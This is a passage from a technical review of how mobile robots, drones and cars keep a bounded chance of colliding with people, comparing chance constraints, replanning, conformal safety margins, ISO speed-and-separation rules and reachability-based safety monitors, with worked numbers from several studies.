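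Adding up the risks avoids the optimism but can make the robot far too cautious. If the drone checks the doorway 30 times instead of three, the sum rises from 2.4% to 24%, although the situation is the same. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, show that the sum grows without limit as the checks become more frequent, whatever the true risk. Treating the moments as independent is little better, because the estimate then approaches 100%. In one simulation of a robot with imprecise steering passing fixed obstacles, the true risk was 1%, but adding the risks gave 23% and assuming independence gave 20%. Janson and colleagues instead simulate many complete runs to estimate how often the robot would collide.

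Checking less often carries its own risk, because a collision can happen between checks. If a person walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot approaching at 1.1 metres per second, they get 1.25 metres closer in half a second. Two checks half a second apart could therefore find them on opposite sides of each other and miss the collision. *ColNav* (Sudha, Hatledal and Coates, 2026) treats time as a third dimension, so that each moving object traces out a tube that widens as its position becomes less certain. The planner then looks for overlaps between whole tubes, which covers the time between checks. However, when the tubes come from probabilities, their stated confidence still applies to each moment separately and not to the whole path.

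de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, measured how far the two kinds of limit diverge. They simulated a robot that planned 20 moments, or four seconds, ahead. The simulated pedestrians moved exactly as the robot's forecasts assumed, so any excess risk came from the planning method. For each method, the table gives the highest risk of any whole plan and the average time the robot took to cross among eight people.

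| Limit on the chance of collision | Highest plan risk, 4 people | Highest plan risk, 8 people | Average time, 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per person at each moment | 12.7% | 23.1% | 11.8 s |
| 0.25% per person at each moment | 0.7% | 1.4% | 16.1 s |
| 0.03% per person at each moment | – | 0.2% | 18.3 s |
| 5% for the whole plan and all people | 1.1% | 1.3% | 15.6 s |

Part of the excess in the top row arises because the limit applied to each person separately. But even with everyone's risks combined, the risk at the riskiest single moment was only 4.6% with four people and 8.7% with eight, while the risk over the whole plan was nearly three times as high in both cases. Fisac and colleagues' estimate has only this second part of the error. If the factor were three there too, a plan at their 1% limit would have a total risk of about 3%, but the factor depends on how the person and the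 robot move.

The lower rows of the table show the drawbacks of dividing a 5% limit among 20 moments and then among eight people. The strictest version guarantees the required safety, but its riskiest plan used only a thirtieth of the permitted risk, and the robot was slowest with this version.

The last row is de Groot and colleagues' own method. It samples 1,237 possible futures, each containing a complete path for every pedestrian, and looks for a robot path that avoids collisions in all but a few of them. Using complete paths accounts for the links between moments, and a mathematical result gives the number of samples needed to keep the plan's risk below 5% with 99% confidence. The method is still cautious, since its riskiest plan used about a quarter of the allowed risk. Stricter limits require more samples, and de Groot and colleagues warn that the computation may become excessive at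 0.5% or below.

### Whether replanning makes up the difference

Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps making new forecasts and can abandon a plan that looked safe at the start. If the person moves towards the drone's path, the forecast risk rises and the drone changes course before a collision happens. The estimate is also more accurate for the next moment than for a distant one, because risk has less time to accumulate.

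This argument is good when the forecast changes gradually and the robot has room to move, but weaker when the forecast changes suddenly. In another simulation by de Groot and colleagues, each pedestrian had a small chance of turning to cross the robot's path. Sometimes a pedestrian turned towards the robot between one plan and the next, and no new plan satisfied the limit. The robot then froze and the pedestrian hit it. This happened three times with the whole-plan limit. There were eight collisions with the 5% limit at each moment and none with the strictest limit at each moment, perhaps because that robot had kept more room from the start.

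The drone is also too slow to escape at the last moment. If the person turns towards it from a metre away, it moves only about 25 centimetres along an axis before she reaches it, which may not be enough to avoid her.

A 1% limit for each encounter would be high for a robot that meets many people, even if the limit held exactly. If the robot passed 100 people with an actual 1% chance of collision each time, it would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Designers who use such a limit therefore rely on replanning to bring the actual risk well below the forecast, and they have to test whether it does.

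Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) made this comparison in simulation in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*. Their robot travelled along a corridor among pedestrians and replanned 20 times a second. They deliberately made its forecasts of people, and its estimate of its own position, either too certain or too uncertain. They counted the robot as too close when its centre was less than 80 centimetres from a person's centre, so not every case was a physical impact. In all 12 combinations of crowd density and error, the robot was too close more often than it had forecast. In the densest crowd, with both estimates too certain, it forecast an average risk of 0.09% but was too close 4.8% of the time.

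Wider forecasts did not reliably help. In the densest crowd, a robot with overly wide forecasts of people reached its goal in 95% of runs. When Serfling and colleagues also made it too uncertain about its own position, the success rate fell to 67%. The robot sped up, and its average forecast collision risk fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. Serfling and colleagues call this effect probability dilution, and it also makes a fixed low β unsafe far ahead of a person who walks straight.

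### Recorded walkers and a simulated drone

In Fisac and colleagues' 2018 experiment, 16 people each walked once in each of three scenes. The researchers replayed the 48 recorded walks to a simulated drone that either estimated β or kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. All three versions used the same planner, 1% limit and FaSTrack controller. For each flight, they measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its goal.

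| Scene | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Same walk with a spill missing from the drone's map | Usually largest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| Walk to two known goals, then back to the start, which was not on the list | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

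In the first scene, estimating β did not hurt the drone's performance. The drone's confidence in the model started low but soon rose because people walked directly. Fisac and colleagues had expected the drone with a β of 0.05 to be slower here, but it wasn't, so this scene was too easy to show a difference between the three methods.

The spill scene gives the best evidence that estimating β helps, because the drone that estimated it did better on both measures. The drone with β fixed at 10 came dangerously close to people even though it replanned continuously, so replanning protects people only if the forecasts respond to what people do.

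More surprisingly, the drone with a β of 0.05 also came closer to people than the one that estimated β. Fisac and colleagues do not explain this. The wide forecast may have assigned too little probability to the route people took, or the drone's long detours may have put it in their way.

In the third scene, estimating β saved time but did not increase the distance between the drone and the person. On the first two legs, the drone could fly more directly than one that always made a wide forecast. On the final leg, the person headed for a place that was not on the drone's list, so its estimate of β fell and its forecast widened.

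In some scenes, estimating β worked better than the two fixed values, which were at opposite ends of the scale. The experiment does not show whether a fixed value in between, such as 1, would have done as well.

The experiment is also too small to test the 1% limit. If each flight had a 1% chance of collision, there would be a 62% chance of no collisions in 48 independent flights. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 flights without a collision. Fisac and colleagues also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration, but they did not measure how often it came too close.

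### Several robots and several people

Bajcsy and colleagues extended the method to groups, where the robots also have to avoid each other and each robot has to combine the risks from everyone nearby.

Planning for all the robots at once quickly becomes too slow, so Bajcsy and colleagues put them in a fixed order of priority. Each robot plans around the people and any higher-priority robots, ignoring the rest, then sends its planned path and tracking error bound to the lower-priority robots. This gives the robots a worst-case guarantee against hitting each other, provided messages arrive reliably and with little delay. A robot low in the order may have to wait or take a longer route.

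To combine the risks from several people, each robot treats their movements as independent:

$$P(\text{collision at } t) \approx 1 - \prod_{i} \bigl(1 - P(\text{collision with person } i \text{ at } t)\bigr)$$

For example, three people who each pose a 0.5% risk give a total of about 1.5%, so the robot rejects a position that would have passed if it had checked each person separately. The limit still applies to each moment separately. Newer planners also apply it this way, including the one in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025), which combines people's risks with this formula at each moment.

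The independence assumption fails when people respond to one another. Two people who meet in a corridor are unlikely to end up in the same spot, and friends tend to move together. In the laboratory test, two people had to walk around each other while two drones flew to their goals. As the people stepped aside, the estimates of β fell and the forecasts widened, as Bajcsy and colleagues had hoped. One drone waited until a person had passed.

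Bajcsy and colleagues also simulated five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25-by-20-metre area of the Berkeley campus. All the robots reached their goals within 98 seconds. Each forecast covered the next two seconds and took about 0.15 seconds per person to compute, while planning took about 0.23 seconds per robot. The tests show that the method can run with groups of this size, but Bajcsy and colleagues did not compare it with another method or report how close the robots came to people.

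Forecasting time matters because people keep moving while the computer works. If the computer handled ten people one after another, it would take 1.5 seconds, long enough for someone to walk 2 metres. Several processors can share the work, but each still has to process every square, action and value on the robot's list.

### Faster forecasts from sampled futures

Lu and colleagues replaced the full calculation with random samples called particles. Each particle starts at the person's current position and is assigned one combination of goal and β, drawn at random from the robot's belief and kept for the whole forecast. It then takes random steps, with probabilities from the noisily rational model. The shares of particles in each square at a given moment, after some smoothing, form the probability map for that moment.

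A graphics chip can move thousands of particles at once. With 8,192 particles and ten possible goals, the program made a ten-step forecast for one person in 8 milliseconds, while an unoptimised version on an ordinary processor took 2.5 seconds. Random sampling adds little error with this many particles. If the true chance of collision at some moment is 1%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points.

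The program runs more slowly with more people because it handles them one at a time. In the trials with five people, it made about 11 forecasts a second, just enough to keep up with the robot's path planner. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. In a second set-up, with two people and eight goals, the program made 45 forecasts a second and a faster planner produced 30 new plans a second. The robot reached 1.1 metres per second and reacted sooner when a forecast changed.

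The trials were less strict about safety than the earlier drone tests. At the trials' 10% threshold, the drone in the door-and-window example would enter the gap after seeing two steps towards the door instead of four. A path could also exceed the threshold but was penalised for it, and if the route planner found no acceptable path in time, the robot kept following its previous one. The robot had no FaSTrack margin for its own errors.

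Lu and colleagues also merged people's maps differently, by keeping only the highest probability in each square. If two people each have a 6% chance of being in a square, the merged map gives 6%, which is below the 10% threshold, whereas treating them as independent gives nearly 12%, which is above it. Keeping only the highest probability makes the robot less likely to freeze in a crowd, but it underestimates the risk where several people's possible paths overlap.

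Because its forecasts were overcautious, the team treated fast movement as very unlikely for anyone standing still. This freed space around people who were waiting or talking, but it also gives the robot less warning when one of them sets off quickly, because the forecast almost rules out a quick start until the camera detects movement.

The team did not report how many near-misses occurred, and they suggest that a method such as FaSTrack could reduce them. FaSTrack would help with near-misses caused by the robot straying from its planned path, but its margin does not cover camera errors or people who move in ways the model doesn't predict.

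People also often changed their movements in response to the robot. The forecasts did not allow for this, so the robot could interpret a step out of its way as a sign of a different goal or a low β. People avoiding the robot may also have prevented some collisions. That explanation does not apply to the 2018 recordings, because a recorded walker cannot step aside. To forecast such reactions, a robot needs a model of the person that takes the robot's own movements into account.

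## Safety margins set from past errors or fixed in advance

A limit on the chance of collision is only as reliable as the forecast used to calculate it, and no model predicts everyone correctly. A designer can reduce the harm from wrong forecasts without fixing the model. One way is to record how far off the robot's forecasts have been and keep the robot that much farther from people. The other is to infer nothing about the person and keep a distance that depends on how quickly the robot can stop.

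### From past errors to a margin

Conformal prediction turns past forecast errors into a margin. Suppose a robot forecasts where a person will be in two seconds, and in nine earlier encounters it was wrong by 5, 8, 11, 14, 18, 22, 29, 37 and 64 centimetres. The designer wants a circle around the next forecast that contains the person 80% of the time. With *n* past errors and a permitted miss rate *m*, the radius is the *k*th smallest error, where

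$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-m) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 8, so the radius is 37 centimetres.

If the new encounter is like the old ones, so that the ten errors could equally well have come in any order, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 37 centimetres. This makes the margin valid whether the robot forecasts with a noisily rational model, a neural network or a straight line, however wrong the model is about people's reasons, although worse forecasts produce a larger margin.

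A 90% target raises the radius to 64 centimetres. A 95% target requires the tenth smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the margin is infinite. The designer would need at least 19 past encounters to get a finite margin at that target.

Coverage is the probability that the circle contains the person, averaged over new encounters and over the sets of past encounters the designer might have collected. A circle based on one particular set can therefore contain people less often than the target. With nine past errors and an 80% target, there is about a 7% chance that the circle will contain fewer than 60% of future people. With 999 errors, the share it contains is nearly always within four percentage points of 80%. A miss does not necessarily mean a collision, because the person may have stepped out of the circle on the side away from the robot.

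In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built these margins into a planner that keeps the robot outside every circle. To limit the miss rate to 5% over the whole journey, they allowed 0.25% at each of 20 time steps, which requires at least 399 recorded journeys. With the 2,000 they had, the formula sets the margin at each step to the fifth-largest error, so the margin used for everyone depends on a few of the worst forecasts.

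Dividing the risk this way is as cautious here as it was for de Groot and colleagues. In a simulation with three pedestrians, the circles held for the whole journey in 498 of 500 tests (99.6%, against a target of 95%). The team also simulated a car crossing a junction with four pedestrians, and it came too close in one of 100 runs. But for that test they calibrated for only 15 of the 30 seconds, used the smallest margin they had found for each forecast length, and let the planner relax the constraint when it had no other solution. The result is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover this planner because it requires a plan that satisfies every margin at every step, which a robot in a crowd may not have.

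### Margins that follow recent misses

A fixed margin can't respond when people start to behave differently. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the miss rate after every observation:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + g\,(m^* - e_t)$$

Here *m*\* is the target, *m*ₜ is the rate the robot currently uses to pick the radius, *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and *g* sets how fast that rate adjusts. With a target of 10% and *g* at 0.05, each miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points and each hit raises it by 0.5. After three misses in a row, the rate is below zero and the formula gives an infinite margin, so the software caps the margin at the farthest the other party could physically move.

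This method needs no assumption that the future resembles the past, but its guarantee is weaker. It promises only that average coverage over *T* steps is at least

$$1 - m^* - \frac{m_0 + g}{g\,T}$$

where *m*₀ is the starting rate. If that is also 10%, the last term is 3/*T*. Over 3,000 steps the robot is assured of 89.9% coverage, but over an encounter of 20 steps it is assured of only 75%. And the misses can all fall at the moment someone turns into the robot's path.

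In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) found something similar in simulation. They trained a robot among people who walked at about 1 metre per second, then sent streams of faster people across its route. The target coverage was 90%, but coverage from adaptive circles was 88% at the tenth time step, 52% at the fortieth and 91% at the eightieth. By the time coverage recovered, the circles had grown to 20 times their original area.

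Forecasts of walkers tend to be wrong mostly along one direction, but a circular safety margin has to grow in every direction to cover those errors. Li, Guo and Li instead use an ellipse that stretches along the direction of recent errors. It took up 60% less floor space on average, and its coverage at the fortieth step was 74%. The robot still collided in 13% to 24% of runs in three kinds of unfamiliar crowd, compared with 2% in the familiar one. They also capped the size of the regions to keep the robot moving, which removes the formal guarantee.

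Without a tight cap, the robot may stop making progress. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that treats adaptive regions as strict limits. Against an oncoming crowd of eight simulated people, its runs averaged 102 seconds and it never reached its goal in time. Their own planner first finds a path that avoids the regions where possible, then checks it against them. If the path fails, the robot tries a short list of manoeuvres, such as slowing or holding still, and brakes if none passes. With this planner, runs averaged 39 seconds and the robot reached the goal without a collision in nine of ten.

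The guarantee allows for moments when no manoeuvre passes the check or the camera has lost track of someone, but each one raises the permitted rate of close approaches. The bound is therefore loosest in the crowds where a tight one matters most.

Sudden jumps in the margin cause similar problems. In Dixit and colleagues' simulation of a drone dodging a frisbee, the planner had a valid plan in only 81% to 84% of runs, compared with about 97% for a standard statistical filter. When the planner had a valid plan, the drone nearly always avoided the frisbee, and it passed much closer to it than it did with the filter.

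### Controlling the size of errors near a person

Conformal prediction counts a miss by a centimetre the same as a miss by a metre. Conformal risk control instead limits the average loss. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a rule about how fast a robot may approach someone.

The rule uses a control barrier function, a number that is positive when the situation is safe and that the robot must not let fall too quickly. Here it is *h* = *d*² − 1, where *d* is the distance to the person in metres, so *h* reaches zero at 1 metre. Leaving out a small allowance for the time between decisions, the robot must satisfy

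$$\dot h + h \ge \lambda$$

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and λ is the safety margin. This limits the closing speed to (*d*² − 1 − λ)/2*d*.

| Distance | Highest closing speed, λ = 0 | Highest closing speed, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | must back away at 0.25 m/s |

The closing speed depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict, so the rule includes a margin, λ, to absorb prediction error. The researchers simulated many encounters and measured the error as the difference between the left-hand side of the rule under the predicted and the actual human movement. They chose the smallest λ that the error exceeded by no more than 0.01 on average. They then trained a small neural network to set λ for each scene, so the margin is larger where predictions tend to be poor and smaller where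 they tend to be good.

They tested it in 500 simulated runs through crowds, using a model of pedestrians trained on real recordings.

| Margin | Runs with a collision | Runs that broke the rule | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the scene | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin is the best of the three. With the fixed margin, the robot moved so cautiously that it usually failed to arrive, and it still collided more often, perhaps because a slow robot spends longer among people.

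The evidence for this method is the drop in collisions, and the theorem behind its 99% safety target adds little. The theorem covers one step of a tenth of a second at a time, so, as with the drone's 1% limit, the risk over a whole run can be much higher. It also requires an extra margin on top of λ. Limiting the average excess to 0.01 guarantees 99% safety only if the robot adds at least 0.01/0.01, or 1, to λ, but the published algorithm uses λ alone. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot misses the 99% target and attribute this to errors in the network that estimates the margin.

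### When the robot changes how people move

The nine errors in the first example help predict the tenth only if the tenth encounter is like the earlier ones. Lindemann and colleagues state that, for this to hold, the robot's movements must not change how people move. Fisac and colleagues assumed the same about their walker. People violate this assumption when they step aside for a delivery robot.

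How much a robot needs to account for people's reactions to it varies a lot. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set one robot's safety margins using simulated crowds with no robot in them. For a second robot, they simulated how people would react to its current plan, recomputed the margins and planned again. Among ten people, coverage was 82% to 85% with the first method and 90% to 93% with the second. Both exceed the 75% guaranteed for a full forecast, and the first robot reached its goal without a collision at least as often as the second. The simulated people in the test followed the same rules as those in the robot's simulator, which no real crowd will do.

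Their guarantee against collision for a whole plan provides no assurance at these settings. It subtracts 5% from 100% for each person at each step, so ten people over five steps would subtract 250%.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a far worse case. A simulated pedestrian edges away from a car, but the forecast does not account for this. A radius of about 0.54, calibrated without the interaction, gave coverage near zero against a target of 90%, while a radius of about 0.78 restored coverage. Recalibrating after each change to the car's plan did not help at first, because errors recorded under one plan poorly predicted errors under the next.

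Their solution adds an allowance to the safety margin before the car changes its plan. The allowance equals the size of the change multiplied by the most that each unit of change could shift the pedestrian's path. The car then repeats the new plan 1,000 times to collect new prediction errors. This could suit a shuttle that drives the same route every day. For a robot that meets strangers in a corridor, nobody knows the multiplier, and the robot can't repeat each encounter 1,000 times.

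### A person unlike the others

Even with perfect calibration data, a safety margin can meet its target for average coverage and still fail every time for one group of people. Suppose 4% of the people in a hospital corridor use wheelchairs, and the forecasts for them are so poor that the circle never contains them. If the circle contains everyone else 99% of the time, overall coverage is 95%, which meets the robot's target.

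A designer can calibrate the margin separately for wheelchair users if the robot can recognise a wheelchair and has enough recordings. Groups defined by a hidden state are harder to calibrate for, because the robot has to infer a person's group before it can choose the margin. It could keep separate error records for people with high and low estimates of β. The estimate would only need to separate people whose movements the robot tends to forecast well from those whose movements it tends to forecast badly.

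### Distances that ignore who the person is

Factories have long used a simpler rule, speed and separation monitoring, to deal with unpredictable people. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, the robot adjusts its speed based on its measured distance from a person and stops if the distance falls below a minimum. The rule had its own clause in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization titled *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. Its content is now part of ISO 10218-2, the 2025 standard for industrial robot installations, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions.

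The minimum distance has to cover everything that can happen before the robot is at rest. For a robot moving at a steady speed, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 amounts to

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + b + c + z$$

where *v*ₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and *v*ᵣ the robot's speed towards her. The robot takes *t*ᵣ to react and *t*ₛ to stop, and travels a distance *b* while braking. The term *c* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach before the sensor detects it, and *z* for errors in the measured positions. Unless the system measures the person's speed, the specification assumes that she walks straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second.

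A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second might take 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. Both times are illustrative.

| What the distance covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walking | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| The robot moving before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Reach past the sensor | | 0.20 m |
| Measurement errors | | 0.10 m |
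| Total | | 1.19 m |

If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and can then stop in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to 0.66 metres. This is why the robot slows down as someone approaches instead of running at full speed until it has to stop.

Guarding against every possible movement left the drone without a usable plan, because it had to stay clear of the walker for nearly 15 seconds. The arm needs to guard against her for only 0.4 seconds, which is short enough to make planning for the worst case practical. An engineer can check most of the terms with a stopwatch and a tape measure. The rule also treats the wheelchair user, the distracted visitor and the colleague in a hurry alike.

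The formula has no term for attention, rationality or willingness to yield, so a measured walking speed can shorten the distance but an inferred trait can't. ISO's public list of topics for *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the second part of ISO 10218, doesn't mention inferred characteristics of the person either. It includes speed limits, minimum separation distances and monitored standstill. The detailed clauses may allow more than the list shows, so a manufacturer might still be able to argue for credit for an inferred trait through its own risk assessment.

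These rules do not cover most of the robots in the research on β. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes airborne robots, healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore does not apply to the drone, the hospital delivery robot, or most machines that would meet strangers.

### The same swerve under three methods

The methods fail in different ways when the walker steps around a spill. A robot that estimates β can widen its forecast without any record of earlier swerves, but it may miss a gentle drift or become confident of the wrong goal.

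A fixed conformal margin covers the swerve only if enough of the recorded walkers also swerved. The adaptive version widens the margin after misses, but at first only to a larger error that has already been recorded. If none of those errors came from a swerve, the margin barely grows until repeated misses push it to the cap. The separation rule is unaffected because it already allows for her coming straight at the robot. It fails if she runs, since at 3 metres per second she would reach the arm in the example just before it stopped.

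| Method | What it assumes | Space it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating β | The listed goals and action values roughly fit this person | Little for a predictable person, more after a surprise |
| Conformal margin | New errors resemble recorded ones, or misses even out over time | The same for everyone at first, set by the worst recorded errors |
| Speed and separation | Nobody approaches faster than the assumed speed, and a stopped robot is harmless | The same for everyone, set by the robot's speed and brakes |

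The areas these methods cover can be roughly compared for forecasts of about half a second. The separation rule's allowance for the person's own movement, 0.64 metres in any direction, covers 1.29 square metres. In the crowds that Li, Guo and Li simulated, the adaptive circles averaged 0.89 square metres and the ellipses 0.35, but the ellipses missed the person 12% to 21% of the time. Fisac and colleagues didn't report a comparable area for β, and nobody seems to have tested all three methods on the same recordings of people.

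A planner can also combine these methods, using β to choose an efficient path, recorded errors to widen its forecasts, and a separation rule to stop the robot if both are wrong. For a slow robot on a factory floor, the separation rule provides most of the safety, and better inference mainly saves time. The rule helps much less with a car on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous, or with a drone that a person can walk into while it hovers.

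## Safety monitors that guard only against plausible human actions

A car on a motorway or a hovering drone can't make itself safe just by stopping, so it has to check whether it will still be able to avoid a collision a few seconds from now. A safety monitor makes this check continuously and overrides the planner only when a collision is about to become unavoidable. How early it has to intervene depends largely on which human actions the designer chooses to guard against.

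### A game against someone who wants a collision

Engineers find the states from which a robot can't escape a collision by treating the encounter as a game. The robot tries to keep its distance, and an imaginary opponent with the person's abilities tries to close it. Real pedestrians don't behave like this opponent, but a robot that can escape the opponent can also escape anyone with the same actions available.

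The value function, *V*, gives the smallest gap that will occur if both sides play as well as they can. A computer calculates it backwards, one time step at a time:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H \in U_H} V_k(x')\Bigr\}$$

The state *x* contains the positions of the robot and the person, and *x′* is the state after the robot takes action *u*ᴿ and the person takes action *u*ᴴ. The function ℓ(*x*) measures how far they are from a collision now, and it is negative if they have already collided. *V*ₖ covers the next *k* steps, starting from *V*₀ = ℓ. The set *U*ᴴ contains the actions the person may take. The inner minimum assumes the person responds to each robot action in the worst possible way, and the outer minimum ensures that a wide gap later can't cancel out a collision now. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*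 (2025) gives the version for a robot on its own, which has no minimum over human actions.

The backward reachable tube contains every state where *V* is zero or less. For example, suppose the drone and the walker face each other in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. She walks at 1 metre per second, the drone retreats at 0.25, and they collide if the gap falls to 0.15 metres. If she walks straight at the drone, the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres over two seconds, so the tube contains every gap up to 1.65 metres. At a gap of 2 metres, *V* is 0.35 because the gap would still be 35 centimetres above the collision distance after the worst possible two seconds, so the planner can keep control.

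The person is faster than the drone, so the tube keeps growing as the designer plans for a longer period. Over ten seconds it reaches 7.65 metres. The monitor's guarantee covers only the period the designer chose.

A planner can also work forwards, computing everywhere the person could be at each future moment and choosing a path that avoids all of it. In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) explain that this is more restrictive because it leaves out the robot's ability to change course when it sees what the person does, whereas the backward game includes a robot response at every step. Under the backward game, the drone in a wide room could set off across the walker's possible path as long as it could still turn back if she approached.

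### Why guarding against everything causes so many interventions

Leung and colleagues tested a full-size experimental car with a full tube, which allows every action the other driver's car can physically perform. Two cars started side by side and had to swap lanes at an average of about 8 metres per second. For safety, the other driver controlled either a virtual car with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale model. Computing the tube for seven quantities, on a coarse grid of about 10 million points, took roughly 70 hours. On the road, the computer only had to look up the stored values, which it could do 100 times a second.

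The robot car avoided the other car even when the other driver swerved carelessly towards it. But in one simulation it also swerved away as soon as it took control, even though the other car stayed in its lane. Two cars side by side at similar speeds, as is common on multi-lane roads, are already inside the tube, because there would be no time to escape if the other driver suddenly turned.

Leung and colleagues made the interventions at the edge of the tube gentler. A simple monitor switches to the single best escape manoeuvre, whereas theirs allows any action that keeps the value from falling and picks one close to the original plan. Their monitor was almost as safe, with less hard braking and sharp swerving. However, the tube stayed the same size, so the monitor still intervened in the same situations.

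To make the tube smaller, the designer has to remove actions from *U*ᴴ. If the designer assumes the walker in the corridor can stand still or walk away but not approach, the tube shrinks from 1.65 metres to 0.15.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, used a forecast of the other car's behaviour to narrow the actions the monitor guards against. They sorted driving data into six modes, such as braking or turning left, and precomputed a tube for each mode from its range of accelerations and turning rates. The monitor uses the tube for the forecast mode, or the full tube if the forecast fits none of the modes. In five of six simulated cases, the robot car strayed less from its path on average than it did with the full tube. In the sixth, avoiding the other car brought the robot car close to a kerb, and a second monitor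 that guarded against kerbs then pushed it further off course.

The human car in these simulations drove exactly as forecast, so the simulations didn't test what happens when the forecast is wrong. Li and colleagues state that safety holds only with the probability that the forecast is right times the probability that the mode is right. If both probabilities are 90%, safety holds with a probability of 81%.

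### From a belief to a set of allowed actions

A robot that keeps a belief about the person can use it to decide which human actions to guard against. It computes the probability of each action, averaged over the belief, and keeps those whose probability is above a threshold. It then ignores the probabilities and treats every remaining action as equally possible.

The four-direction walker shows the effect. Suppose the robot considers only β = 1 and β = 10, and the threshold is 1%.

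| Belief in β = 10 | Straight step | Step left (same for right) | Step back | Actions the robot guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 98% | 0.8% | 0.3% | Straight |
| 90% | 95% | 1.9% | 0.7% | Straight, left, right |
| 50% | 77% | 10% | 4% | All four |

In the middle row, a step to the left is 50 times less likely than a straight step, but the robot guards against both equally. A small drop in the belief in β = 10 can also make the set much larger. The sideways steps return when the belief drops below about 95%, and the backward step returns below about 86%.

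Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, used this rule to forecast where a walker could go, and the planner avoided that whole area. The calculation runs forward, but it uses the same rule for choosing actions as later monitors. In their main example, the robot considers two possible goals, but the person walks to a point halfway between them. In simulation, a robot using an ordinary Bayesian forecast collided with her, while a robot using the new forecast kept clear of the middle. The team also demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot and a real person.

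The ordinary forecast fails because it spreads probability over many possible paths, which is also why a fixed low β is unsafe far ahead of someone who walks straight. Suppose that at each step a person has a 40% chance of moving towards the left goal, a 40% chance of moving towards the right goal and a 20% chance of moving straight between them. The chance of five middle steps in a row is 0.03%, so a planner with a 1% limit would treat the place they lead to as free. With a threshold of 10% per action, every middle step stays in the set, and so does the place five steps ahead.

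For the forecast to work, the robot's belief has to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, but its exact probabilities don't have to be right. Bansal and colleagues show that the forecast will cover the person if she takes only actions that are likely given her real aim, and all of those actions also pass the threshold under the robot's belief. If the designer sets the threshold too high, the forecast becomes too optimistic.

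They also calculated how long a robot would need to recognise rational behaviour. Their simulated person either walks straight with small deviations or moves in random directions, and the robot starts with a 90% belief that she moves randomly. To reach a 90% belief that she is rational, it needs 3.2 seconds if she walks perfectly straight and 11.2 seconds if she keeps veering off by about 15 degrees, the least informative behaviour the calculation allowed. At 1 metre per second, she would cover about 3 to 11 metres. In many corridors, she would pass a robot that starts out this cautious before it stopped guarding against random movement.

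### Drivers who lead and drivers who follow

Removing actions is harder in traffic, because what a driver is likely to do depends on what the robot does. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that accounts for this. This work is separate from the planner that estimates a driver's depth of reasoning. In the monitor's model, a driver is either a leader or a follower. A follower takes the robot's planned path as given and chooses a good response to it. A leader chooses the path that suits her best, expecting the robot to adapt.

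Suppose the robot car wants to enter a roundabout just ahead of an approaching driver. If the driver is a follower, she slows down to let it in, but if she is a leader, she keeps her speed because she expects the robot to wait. For either role, the noisily rational model here assigns probabilities to whole two-second paths. The reward scores each path on speed, comfort, progress, staying on course and avoiding a collision, with weights learned from recorded driving.

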